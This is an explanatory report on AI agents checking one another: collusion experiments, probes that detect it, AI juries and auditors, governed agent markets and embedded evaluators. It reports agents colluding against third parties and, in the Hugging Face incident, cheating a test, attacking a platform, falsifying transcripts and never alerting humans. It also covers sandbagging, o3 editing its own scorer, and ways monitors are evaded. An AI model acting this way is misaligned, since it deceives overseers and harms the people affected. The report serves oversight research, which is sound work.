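| One language model, one older kind of learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results support several of Drexler's conditions. Agents with different planning horizons, information or learning methods colluded less, and five agents did not sustain collusion during the experiment. But adding a third agent raised prices further before a fourth and fifth brought them down, so one more checker would not necessarily help. Using models of different sizes gave almost no protection, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. A ministry that used a vendor's large model to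 write plans and its small model to check them could have the same problem.

Agents in different roles can also collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which online platforms and their sellers independently learned complementary strategies that exploited the weaknesses of AI shopping assistants. It also cites an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which language models with lasting memory, acting as firms, divided up markets without communicating directly.

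Instructions not to collude may help a little. Keppo and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-5-mini responded to them, but other researchers have found that prohibitions alone do not stop collusion when agents are under pressure to perform.

Reading the agents' written reasoning is not a reliable safeguard either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine language models in markets of two and three sellers. The most collusive model openly stated that it aimed to cooperate, but its reasoning did not accurately describe how it set prices. The model whose reasoning described its pricing most accurately also kept prices above the competitive level.

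Price experiments are only a partial guide to how AI systems would check each other. A price cut takes effect at once and benefits the seller that makes it, while a report has no effect until a person reads it and acts on it. But the experiments do show that current models can sustain cooperation that harms a third party, without the abilities Yudkowsky attributes to superintelligence.

### The Hugging Face incident

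In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's report on the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 took part in the attack.

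Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they worked together on ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Among 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused because it considered the activity malicious. When another agent proposed emailing a researcher for access to data, a peer vetoed the idea and the agent complied. Such objections rarely changed what the agents did. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

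None of the agents reported the attack to a human. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered alerting anyone, though the researchers used AI to search the records and may have missed some. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to report and did not look for one. Some raised their concerns with the other agents instead, treating the group as a suitable authority.

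If the 700 participants had acted independently, each with even a 1% chance of alerting somebody, the chance that none would do so would have been less than 0.1%. But about 95% of the agents involved were instances of the same internal OpenAI model, so they were far from independent and more like the 20 copies than the 20 separate systems.

The incident calls into question how easily developers can establish conditions that discourage collusion, since OpenAI had intended to prevent the agents from communicating and they did so anyway. It was not a test of Drexler's design, because these agents were not there to check each other. Apart from the number of agents, nearly every condition on his list favoured collusion. The agents were alike, could talk freely once they had found a channel, stayed in contact for days and could see much of what the others were doing.

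The case also fits Yudkowsky's account only partly. The agents did cooperate despite their developer's precautions, but their written reasoning was mostly about being useful to their "peers", not about calculated bargains, and their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. A researcher told the investigators that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in some settings, which might explain their behaviour, but the investigators did not examine this.

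Many agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group, and the investigators did not notice any trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. The calculation about silence depends on each system looking after its own score, so a bonus for reporting collusion might have had little effect on agents willing to sacrifice theirs.

There was at least one similar case. In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* described about 18,000 posts on a small public website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents shared answers to their tasks and ways around their restrictions. The researchers who found the posts think these agents were probably a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face. The researchers use "collude" to mean cooperating for an advantage the developers did not intend, so the term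 covers more than cooperation among checkers.

### Detecting collusion from inside the models

Even when agents don't mention a scheme, people may still find signs of it in the models' internal activations. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes to recognise the activations of agents instructed to collude. They then combined the probe scores from all the agents in a group, for instance by checking whether a few scores stood out from the rest.

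The probes were trained on simulated committee meetings, but one test used a very different setting, a blackjack game in which one agent counted cards and secretly signalled to a partner through ordinary conversation. For each of four open models, the best detection method scored a colluding game higher than an honest one at least 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

AI monitors that read only the conversation did much worse. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5, when asked to look for suspicious behaviour, flagged every game as collusion, including the honest ones. Even with examples from the probes' training data, a Claude Sonnet model caught only 11 of 20 colluding games.

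The accuracy of the probes depends on the method used to combine the scores. No single method was best for every model and task, and the highest figures come from picking the best one after seeing the results. Choosing a method is hard partly because a group of *n* agents contains 2*ⁿ* − *n* − 1 possible sets of two or more colluders, which for 20 agents is 1,048,555. A test that is good at finding one strongly suspicious pair may miss a faint signal spread over ten agents. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in all such cases, and doubt that one exists.

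Monitors can gain accuracy by collecting evidence over time. After each meeting, they calculate how many times more likely the observed signals would be with collusion than without it, and multiply the results. If they raise the alarm only when the product reaches 20, the chance of accusing an innocent group is at most 1 in 20, however long they watch. If each meeting's signals were 1.5 times as likely under collusion, the product would pass 20 after eight meetings. But this guarantee requires an accurate model of how honest agents behave, and monitors may not have one for a new kind of work.

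Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose 100 of a ministry's 100,000 AI meetings involve collusion, and a detector catches 99% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It will flag 99 colluding meetings and 999 honest ones, so only about one alarm in eleven will be real. The ministry could use the alarms to choose cases for investigation, but not as proof.

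A bigger gap in the evidence concerns collusion that nobody instructed. The probes worked only partly in settings where collusion arose by itself, perhaps because agents told to collude have different activations from agents that drift into it. A detector would be most useful in these settings. In one of them, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 episodes of collusion.

Colluders might also change their behaviour if they know about the probes. Rose and colleagues cite a test by Das and colleagues in which agents learned they were being monitored. The probes still tended to score colluding agents higher than honest ones, but the number of colluders scoring above a fixed alarm level could fall sharply.

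Finally, probes need access to a model's activations. Developers have this access for their own models, as does anyone who runs an open model, but a ministry that buys advice from a closed model does not. It could ask each vendor to run the probes, but it would depend on the vendors to report on their own systems. If it suspected two vendors' models of colluding, both vendors would have to share their scores before anyone could combine them.

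## Juries, audits and sanctions among AI agents

Detecting a fault, or an agreement to hide one, does not undo it. Suppose one of the city's AI systems notices that the purchasing agent has overpaid for flood pumps. Four more things have to happen before the discovery protects anybody:

1. **Report.** The system has to tell somebody who can act, through a channel that the purchasing agent can't block. None of the agents in the Hugging Face incident did this.
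2. **Judgement.** Somebody has to decide whether the accusation is true, using evidence that neither the accuser nor the accused can alter.
3. **Penalty.** Somebody has to freeze the agent, narrow its duties or remove it. That takes control over something the agent needs, such as its budget, its passwords or the computers it runs on.
4. **Repair.** Somebody with authority over the city's contracts has to cancel the order or recover the money, and then look for other decisions that relied on the bad one.

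Anyone who controls one of these steps can defeat the check. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) places that control with the platform that hosts the agents, which determines what they may do, how they settle disputes and what happens after a violation. Agents that meet on the open internet have no shared system for deciding these things. The city can therefore discipline the agents it hosts, but it can only refuse to deal with a supplier's agent.

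Software can impose some penalties without a judge. In Ruan and Zhang's AgentCity design, a program freezes any agent that uses outside tools more than 40 times on a task, or whose reasoning strays too far from its mandate by a statistical measure. Human adjudicators set the limits. Automatic penalties are fast and involve no jury that could be captured, but an agent that overpaid for pumps in a single order might stay within every limit, so somebody has to weigh the evidence in cases like that.

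### A hundred agents and 71 conjectures

Google DeepMind tested whether AI agents could govern themselves in *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, a paper it posted on December 4, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries*, the researchers simulated 100 agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures. Most of the agents ran on two Gemini 4 models. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check whether a proof is valid, and added them to a shared library. The researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 sets of conditions.

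Without tools for governing themselves, the agents let fraudulent proofs build up to between 44% and 50% of the total. With the tools, the system retracted every fraudulent proof tested and expelled every offender, without sanctioning any honest agent. Nobody had specifically told the agents to monitor each other.

The agents lost this protection when a dishonest bloc held about half of the system. The bloc could take over juries of peers and use them to expel honest agents. Independent juries, and juries of agents designated as "police", resisted takeover better, probably because a bloc gains no seats on a jury drawn from outside the group it dominates. But somebody has to appoint the police, and a bloc that can influence the appointments can capture the police too. Madison wanted each branch of government to have little say in appointing members of the others for much the same reason.

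The takeovers also show that a proof checker such as Lean can determine whether a proof is valid but cannot make a hostile majority act on the result.

Where software can do the checking, a jury may not be necessary at all. *OPAL* (2026) describes coding agents that rewrote existing Lean proofs to improve a measured score, under three levels of enforcement:

| Rules | Results accepted, out of 30 | Fabricated | Genuine |
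|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced by software | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| Given as advice | 27 | 2 | 25 |
| None | 27 | 13 | 14 |

The zero in the first row is true by definition, because the researchers counted a result as fabricated if the full set of rules would have rejected it. The last column is more informative. The project lost no genuine work under enforcement, and without rules nearly half of the accepted results were worthless. The results accepted without rules also looked better, with a median improvement of 32.6% compared with 20.3% under enforcement. In one case that the rules caught, an agent replaced a proof with "sorry", the word Lean users write to mark a proof as unfinished. This made the proof very quick to process but left the theorem unproved.

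### The arithmetic of a captured jury

Suppose the city draws a jury at random from a large pool of agents, and the majority decides. Suppose also that dishonest jurors always vote together and honest ones always vote correctly. If a fraction *d* of the pool is dishonest, a jury with an odd number *n* of members has a dishonest majority with probability

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *dᵏ*(1 − *d*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

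where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors from *n*.

| Dishonest share of the pool | Jury of 5 | Jury of 15 | Jury of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.4% | less than 0.1% |
| 30% | 16% | 5% | 2% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% | 85% |

Larger juries help only while honest agents are the majority of the pool. At 50% the size makes no difference, and above 50% a larger jury is more likely to be dishonest. (In a pool of exactly 100 agents, each draw changes who is left, so with 30 dishonest agents the figure for a jury of 15 falls to 3.7%.)

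Even a small risk of a dishonest majority matters if juries sit often. If the risk is 5% in each case, the chance of it happening at least once in 20 cases is 64%.

Expulsions then change the pool. If 45 of 100 agents are dishonest and captured juries expel ten honest ones, dishonest agents make up half of the remaining 90. Each further expulsion of an honest agent makes the next one easier. Honest juries shift the pool the other way by expelling dishonest agents, so when the two sides are nearly equal, the first few verdicts may decide which wins. The city could have a person review every expulsion, at least while the pool is new.

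A bloc can also grow by copying itself. If 20 of 100 agents are dishonest, and each makes three copies that become eligible for jury service, the bloc has 80 of the 160 places in the jury pool. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Giving each owner one place would prevent it, but only if the city knows who owns each agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that even what seems to be a single agent today is often an ensemble of instances based on several models, and that AI systems can copy, split and merge.

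Raising the number of votes needed for expulsion protects dishonest agents as well as honest ones. If expulsion takes 12 votes out of 15, a bloc with half of the pool has enough votes to expel an honest agent only about 2% of the time. But any four jurors can block an expulsion, and the same bloc has at least four seats 98% of the time. Even a bloc with 30% of the pool has at least four seats 70% of the time. The city might accept this if a freeze, which it can reverse, took only a simple majority.

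### Agreement without a trusted counter

All these figures depend on someone honest to draw the jury, count the votes and show everyone the same result. In 1980, the computer scientists Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that if nobody can fill that role, a group of *n* parties, of which up to *f* may be faulty in any way, can be sure of reaching agreement only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1.

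Three agents cannot cope with one liar. Suppose agent A tells B to pay an invoice and tells C to refuse it. When B and C compare instructions, B hears that A told C to refuse, but can't tell whether A gave two different instructions or C is lying. Now add a fourth agent, D. If A lies by telling B and C to pay and D to refuse, the three exchange reports, find the same two-to-one majority for paying, and all pay. If A is honest and D lies about A's instruction, B and C each have two true accounts against one false one.

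The theorem assumes that messages arrive within a known time, that each agent knows who sent each message, and that an agent can lie about what others told it. Unforgeable digital signatures remove the one-third limit, because C could then show B exactly what A had signed. If messages can also be delayed unpredictably, the limit returns even with signatures.

By this standard, 100 agents can tolerate 33 faulty ones, well below the half that a bloc needs to capture a peer jury. A jury of 15 that had to run its own count could tolerate only four. If 30% of the pool were dishonest, such a jury would have five or more dishonest members 48% of the time. The jury might still reach agreement, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

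The guarantee covers only agreement among the honest agents. They could all agree on the wrong verdict, for example because they share a blind spot about pump prices.

A city can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping the count itself. *How a Prediction Dies* (2026) describes AITRAP, a society of language-model agents with a public ledger that any agent can read. Agents can add entries but cannot alter old ones. If the city published its juries' votes this way, an agent could not give two others different accounts of its vote, but the city would depend on whoever ran the ledger.

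### Judging what no program can check

The DeepMind experiment dealt with mathematics, where an honest juror can run a program to learn whether a proof is valid. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, ranks proof checkers as the hardest verification method to game, followed by tests that run a program's code, and then an AI model's own judgement. Persuasion cannot get a wrong proof past a proof checker, but instructions hidden in a document can mislead an AI judge. According to the survey, most research on language-model agents relies on the weaker methods.

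Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Viva La Vida*, describe a system that worked on an open mathematical problem without a proof checker. Three AI models had to approve an attempted solution unanimously. In 10 of 12 verification rounds, at least one model returned an error or an unreadable answer, which the system counted as a rejection. No solution could have been accepted in those rounds, and nothing alerted the researchers to this. One model also approved three attempts that claimed to solve the problem but that another model rejected. The unanimity rule kept the system from announcing those three as solutions, but a correct proof would have had little chance of being accepted. Xu and colleagues conclude that such systems have to distinguish abstention from rejection. An AI jury needs the same rule, because otherwise anyone who can make one juror crash can block a verdict.

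Honest jurors' mistakes also make juries less reliable. With 30% of the pool dishonest, a jury of 15 reaches the right verdict 95% of the time if its honest members are always right. If they are right only 80% of the time, and err independently, each juror drawn has a 56% chance of voting correctly (0.7 × 0.8), and the jury is right 68% of the time. If they are right 70% of the time, each juror's chance drops to 49%, and adding jurors makes the right verdict less likely. A dishonest bloc much smaller than half the pool can therefore control verdicts on hard questions.

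How far the DeepMind result applies to the city depends on the accusation. Jurors can check whether the pumps arrived and whether three other suppliers were asking less, but they can't check in the same way whether the city needed pumps at all. A biased purchasing agent could do most of its harm in deciding what the city needs.

The city can make some of these disputes checkable by setting the test in advance. In AITRAP, an agent can register a claim about a regularity in the data, and other agents can challenge it with something of value at stake. The first agent can also specify beforehand what result would refute its claim. A flood-forecasting agent might have to name a river level that would discredit its forecast, which would leave less for a jury to argue about later.

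Another approach is to limit what an AI judge may decide. *AskALCF* (2026), a system for answering questions from supercomputer users, lets an AI judge change the diagnosis of a failed answer only when that diagnosis is based on evidence the judge can test. Human experts control replies to users and changes to the system.

### AI systems that audit AI records

Many offences will reach a jury only if somebody reads the agents' records, and there may be far too many records for people to read. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, many of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, so a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one transcript of that length and more than 30 years of full-time work to read 1,300. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents and used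 about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

Wijk and colleagues describe those agents as "often-unreliable". An AI classifier was so bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the test's scorer from attempts to tamper with its logs that they merged the two categories. More access helped the investigators correct a mistake of their own. They had taken "PHASEONE" to be a stage of some project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. When they pointed out gaps in their second report, OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

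About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained faked passages. The agents believed that an AI model would read their transcripts when scoring them, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. All the fakes METR found were small, but they show why an auditor needs a record that the audited system cannot write to.

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) highlights two more of METR's warnings. One of the analyst models, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR also had no reliable protection against analyst models that set out to deceive it. OpenAI had been running GPT-5.6 Sol in the experiments that METR was investigating, so part of the audit relied on a model closely related to those under investigation. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether models go easier on others from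 the same company. *Who Audits the Auditors?* asks whether an AI system could make its auditor less independent just by explaining its own point of view, and GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour suggests that this might happen even when the system isn't trying to persuade.

Hall and Thompson tested five AI auditors on METR transcripts that people had already labelled, so they could count the auditors' errors. When set to wrongly flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. In one of the easier cases, OpenAI's o3 had edited the scoring function to give itself full marks, and every auditor recognised this as cheating. Most of the sandbagging came from models that researchers had told to sabotage a task, so the 80% figure may not hold for models that sandbag unprompted. Two newer models, Claude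 Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to do the audit.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not for catching every case. Suppose 2% of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. An auditor with those error rates flags 160 of the 200 guilty transcripts and 490 innocent ones. It misses 40, and three-quarters of its accusations are false. But the city can still work out the true rate from the share of transcripts flagged, which is 6.5%:

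(6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 2%.

This calculation works only if the auditor's error rates on the city's records match those in the test. If the auditor flagged 6% of the city's innocent transcripts, the calculation would give 3.3%, which is two-thirds too high.

A second AI auditor may not reliably check the first. *SurvAIval* (2026) used two AI judges to decide whether agents had acted to preserve themselves in 6,944 test runs. The judges' agreement was 0.90, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On a small set of runs labelled by people, the main judge's agreement with the people was 0.77, while the people's agreement with each other was 0.86. The figures come from different sets of runs, so the comparison is rough, but anyone who looked only at the agreement between the two AI judges would probably have trusted them too much.

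Simple software can catch some of an auditor's mistakes. When the AI judge in *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) finds that an agent has implemented a business rule, it must support the finding with an exact quotation from the agent's files. A program then searches the files for the quotation and rejects the finding if it is missing. A city could require the same of an auditor that accused its purchasing agent. This would catch invented evidence, but not cases where the auditor had misread a genuine invoice or overlooked an offence.

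To find the offences that the auditor missed, people have to read some of the records it passed as clean. They can choose these records at random, and can also plant offences to test whether the auditor catches them. These human checks can also end the chain of auditors. A third AI system to check the second would itself need checking, but a person who reads 50 transcripts closely can measure the errors of a system that has read thousands.

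### What a penalty does to an AI agent

Expelling an agent can protect the city by stopping that agent from doing more harm, and it might also deter others. Stopping the harm depends on keeping the agent out. If a vendor's purchasing agent loses its access on Monday and the vendor connects an identical copy on Tuesday, the expulsion has protected the city from that agent for only a day.

A record of past offences is less useful for an AI agent than for a human employee. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of rule-breaking by 44 model versions on programming tasks, found that the rate can rise or fall sharply from one version to the next. A vendor can also switch the model behind a product without changing the product's name. The city might then punish a model that has improved, or trust one that has become worse. The study recommends that buyers ask vendors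 to disclose which version is in use, report each new version's results on a fixed set of tests, and give notice of any change.

There is little evidence so far that AI agents learn from seeing others punished. In *The Troy Moment* (2026), agents working on shared code could see that a peer had broken a rule and whether it had been punished. One model, Fable, treated the punishment as a reason not to do the same. But when the peer went unpunished, Fable suspected a trap, and in every run with a restricted set of tools it reported the problem instead of breaking the rule. Another model, Sol, made no forbidden edits in either case. Since neither model misbehaved when the peer went unpunished, punishment had no misconduct to reduce. Each condition also had only six or seven runs.

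Deterrence also can't prevent an offence that the agent doesn't recognise. In most of the failed runs in *OPAL*, the agent finished believing that its work was valid. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts more generally that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

AI agents may be reluctant to impose penalties. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) put five agents in charge of a shared resource and let them write their own laws. They readily drafted laws to remove a member but almost never passed them. Whether they passed one depended on when the removal would take effect and whether the ballot named the member to be removed. These removals were meant to save a group short of resources, so agents might vote differently about an offender, as they apparently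 did in the DeepMind experiment. The researchers could also steer the agents' willingness to remove each other, so whoever writes a jury's instructions may influence its verdicts.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes milder penalties that need no jury vote. After someone verifies a breach, every agent that deals with the offender restricts what it lets the offender do, in proportion to the breach, and lifts the restriction once the offender has put things right. The paper bases this on a hunting band in which even the lowest-ranking member could sanction an accomplished hunter. A bloc would find this system harder to capture than a jury, though it could still try to capture the verification. The paper also proposes tracing each agent's conduct to a legal person, who can pay compensation when the agent can't. It acknowledges that nobody knows whether disapproval from other agents changes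 an AI agent's later conduct.

Mistakes can be repaired without changing anyone's conduct, but some must be caught before they become permanent. The agents in the DeepMind experiment could retract a bad proof, and the city can return a pump or sue the supplier, but it cannot move a misplaced flood wall. When the city cannot reverse an order, it would do better to withhold payment until other systems and residents have had time to object.

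## Companies, governments and outside evaluators as counter-powers

The city controls the auditors, juries and penalties in the flood project, so they can restrain its AI systems but not the city itself. Suppose the mayor wants the overpriced pumps because the supplier paid for the last election campaign. The city can then replace the auditor, rewrite the jury's instructions or ignore the verdict. Similarly, a company that monitors its own models may catch one cheating, but its directors can still release it.

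A counter-power is an organisation that can limit another from outside. A national audit office could limit the city if it had four things. It would need its own information, because auditors who see only the invoices the city selects will find only what the city wants them to find. It would need enough staff and computing power to go through that information, and legal standing, such as a right to demand documents and go to court. It would also need to be able to refuse the city something, such as a signature on its accounts, and survive the consequences. An audit firm that earns most of its income from the city would find it hard to refuse.

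### A labour department that audits a hiring algorithm

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) proposes that governments run AI systems to check those of companies and of other branches of government, and that companies' systems check the government's in return. All three writers belong to a research team at Google. They expect advanced AI to develop as a society of many interacting minds, so they want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents. They say today's main training method, in which people rate a model's answers, is like a parent correcting a child and cannot scale to billions of agents.

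Governments' public AI systems would have explicit values, such as transparency, equity and due process. A court's AI might check whether a government agency's AI makes risk assessments that meet constitutional standards. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule selects people from one group much less often than people from another.

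Suppose the algorithm shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women. Women's selection rate is 67% of men's, and American regulators have long treated a figure below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a million. But if the auditor saw only 20 men and 20 women, with six men and four women shortlisted, the rates would be the same as before and chance would produce such a gap more than half the time. The department therefore needs records of every applicant, including the people the company rejected, though the company may never have recorded their sex.

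The auditor could also submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. It would need the right to run the algorithm and a way to confirm that the company uses the same version on real applicants.

A low ratio doesn't settle the case, because under American law an employer can defend a hiring rule by showing that the job requires it. Somebody then has to decide, for example, whether a warehouse worker must be able to lift 25 kilograms. The company could use its own AI to help argue its side.

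The department also needs lasting authority. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Because the president directs the labour department, an AI auditor inside it could have lost most of its work that day, however good its data. Evans and colleagues suggest giving other branches their own auditors. The order did not bind the courts, which supports that suggestion, but a court can act only when somebody brings it a case.

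The choice of model matters too, because a hiring algorithm and an auditor built on the same model might share blind spots. Evans and colleagues write that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill a role, just as a courtroom works whoever serves as judge, attorney or juror. But if one model filled all three roles, each might have the same blind spots.

The department would do better to run another developer's model on its own computers and have staff who could test it on cases they understood. It could calculate the selection rates with an ordinary spreadsheet. Evans and colleagues doubt that a financial regulator using spreadsheets could catch AI trading platforms that collude, and they are probably right. But they argue mainly by analogy with human institutions and do not test a public auditor.

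### Governed markets of agents

The labour department knows which company to audit, but oversight is harder when the ability that needs it belongs to no single company. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider this case in *Distributional AGI Safety*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform any task that people routinely perform. Developers usually plan to test for it one system at a time, but Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, argue that it might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of which is general on its own.

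Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent divides up the job, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone. Businesses have a reason to work this way because a specialist is often good enough and cheaper than the best general model. The system could also include people. If agents set the objectives and hire humans only for narrow or physical tasks, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the whole as a weaker form of patchwork AGI.

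Such a system could form without anyone noticing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

Tomašev and colleagues would also confine agents to a governed market, where rules shape what the agents can do to each other and to the outside world. The market is one of their four layers of defence, alongside minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring by people and software, and regulation. They acknowledge that the layers together provide strong protection only if their failures are largely uncorrelated.

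The market's rules would protect its users but also give power to whoever ran the market. Some of the main rules appear below, each with a way a dishonest operator could abuse it.

| Rule | Purpose | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent has an identity tied to a legal owner | People can trace harm to somebody responsible | Refusing or cancelling a rival's identity |
| Circuit breakers slow or stop trading when activity looks dangerous | One failure does not set off others | Stopping rivals at a crucial moment |
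| Agents pay a deposit before risky work and lose it if they act maliciously or negligently | Cheating becomes expensive | Ruling against rivals so that they lose their deposits |
| AI judges decide whether work meets a contract | Payment depends on results | Approving an ally's poor work |
| Agents pay fees for filling shared databases with repetitive material | Searches stay accurate for everyone | Setting fees that newcomers cannot afford |

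Requiring deposits could favour the largest firms even if the operator is honest. Suppose an agent can gain £10,000 by cheating and has a 20% chance of being caught, in which case it loses both the gain and its deposit. The deposit must exceed £40,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average, because 80% of £10,000 equals 20% of £40,000. In general, for a gain *G* and a chance of detection *d*, the deposit must exceed *G*(1 − *d*)/*d*. Weaker detection therefore requires larger deposits, which makes the market less competitive because a large vendor can lock up £40,000 for every job more easily than a small one.

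Tomašev and colleagues list capture of the infrastructure among the risks that regulators must manage, and recommend balancing central and decentralised oversight. They want independent bodies to supply the AI judges. But they would register every agent in one central directory, and would hide the details of the monitoring from the agents so that none could learn to evade it. This secrecy makes sense against a dishonest agent, but it also makes it harder for vendors to find out whether the operator treats their agents fairly.

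Suppose the housing ministry hires all its advisers through such a market, and the operator cancels the identities of the agents that assess flood risk. The ministry hears no objection to the estate on the flood plain, and its officials may think nobody had one. It would be harder for an operator to remove advisers this way if the directory, the judges and the circuit breakers had separate owners, if there were a right of appeal to a court, and if agents could take their identity and reputation to another market. An operator that also sells agents has a conflict of interest.

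The market must also attract agents without letting them do much harm. Tomašev and colleagues propose passing outside data through vetted gateways and having people approve any output that could affect the real world, but they warn that a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. They also expect safety checks to make agents slower and more expensive, so buyers may prefer less safe ones. They suggest certificates that would let safer agents charge more.

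An earlier paper led by Tomašev, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), classifies agent economies by whether somebody designed them and by how easily their effects pass into the human economy. By default, nobody designs the economy and its effects pass through easily. A governed market would therefore have to draw agents away from places with fewer rules, which would probably require a law. Tomašev and colleagues say that people still need to build and evaluate several designs, starting with narrow uses.

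### Evaluators inside AI companies

For several years, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it coordinated outside assessments of deception, cyberattacks and other dangers. In *USA* (2026), a written answer to an MP in the UK Parliament, Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said that Britain's AI Security Institute continues to test the most capable models before deployment.

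Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, thinks that testing only the finished model is too late. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose well before the end of development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. A company may also use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. Testing the model alone does not examine the company's monitoring and procedures, which also affect the risk, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has been preparing to do the work itself, but the Hugging Face incident does support the conclusion.

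The terms of METR's access changed during 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot exercise, reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026). A later review of Anthropic's August risk report relied only on the risk report itself. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

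In October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff.

| METR's work at Anthropic | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over publication |
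|---|---|---|
| Review of the August risk report | The internal version of the report | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| Study of research speed, August to October | Internal data, and about 15 interviews with staff | Could redact anything that was not public |
| Embedded team, announced in October | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's risk staff do | No veto, but can redact material in agreed categories and decides what belongs in them |

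The study of research speed examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR judged Anthropic to be improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

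Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This prevents a company from redacting evidence secretly, but the public still has to trust METR about what the redacted evidence showed.

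The public has already learned things through METR's access that it would not otherwise have known. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company was less certain of it. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Criticism can also change what a company publishes. After criticizing Anthropic's February report, METR expected the company to publish a revised version.

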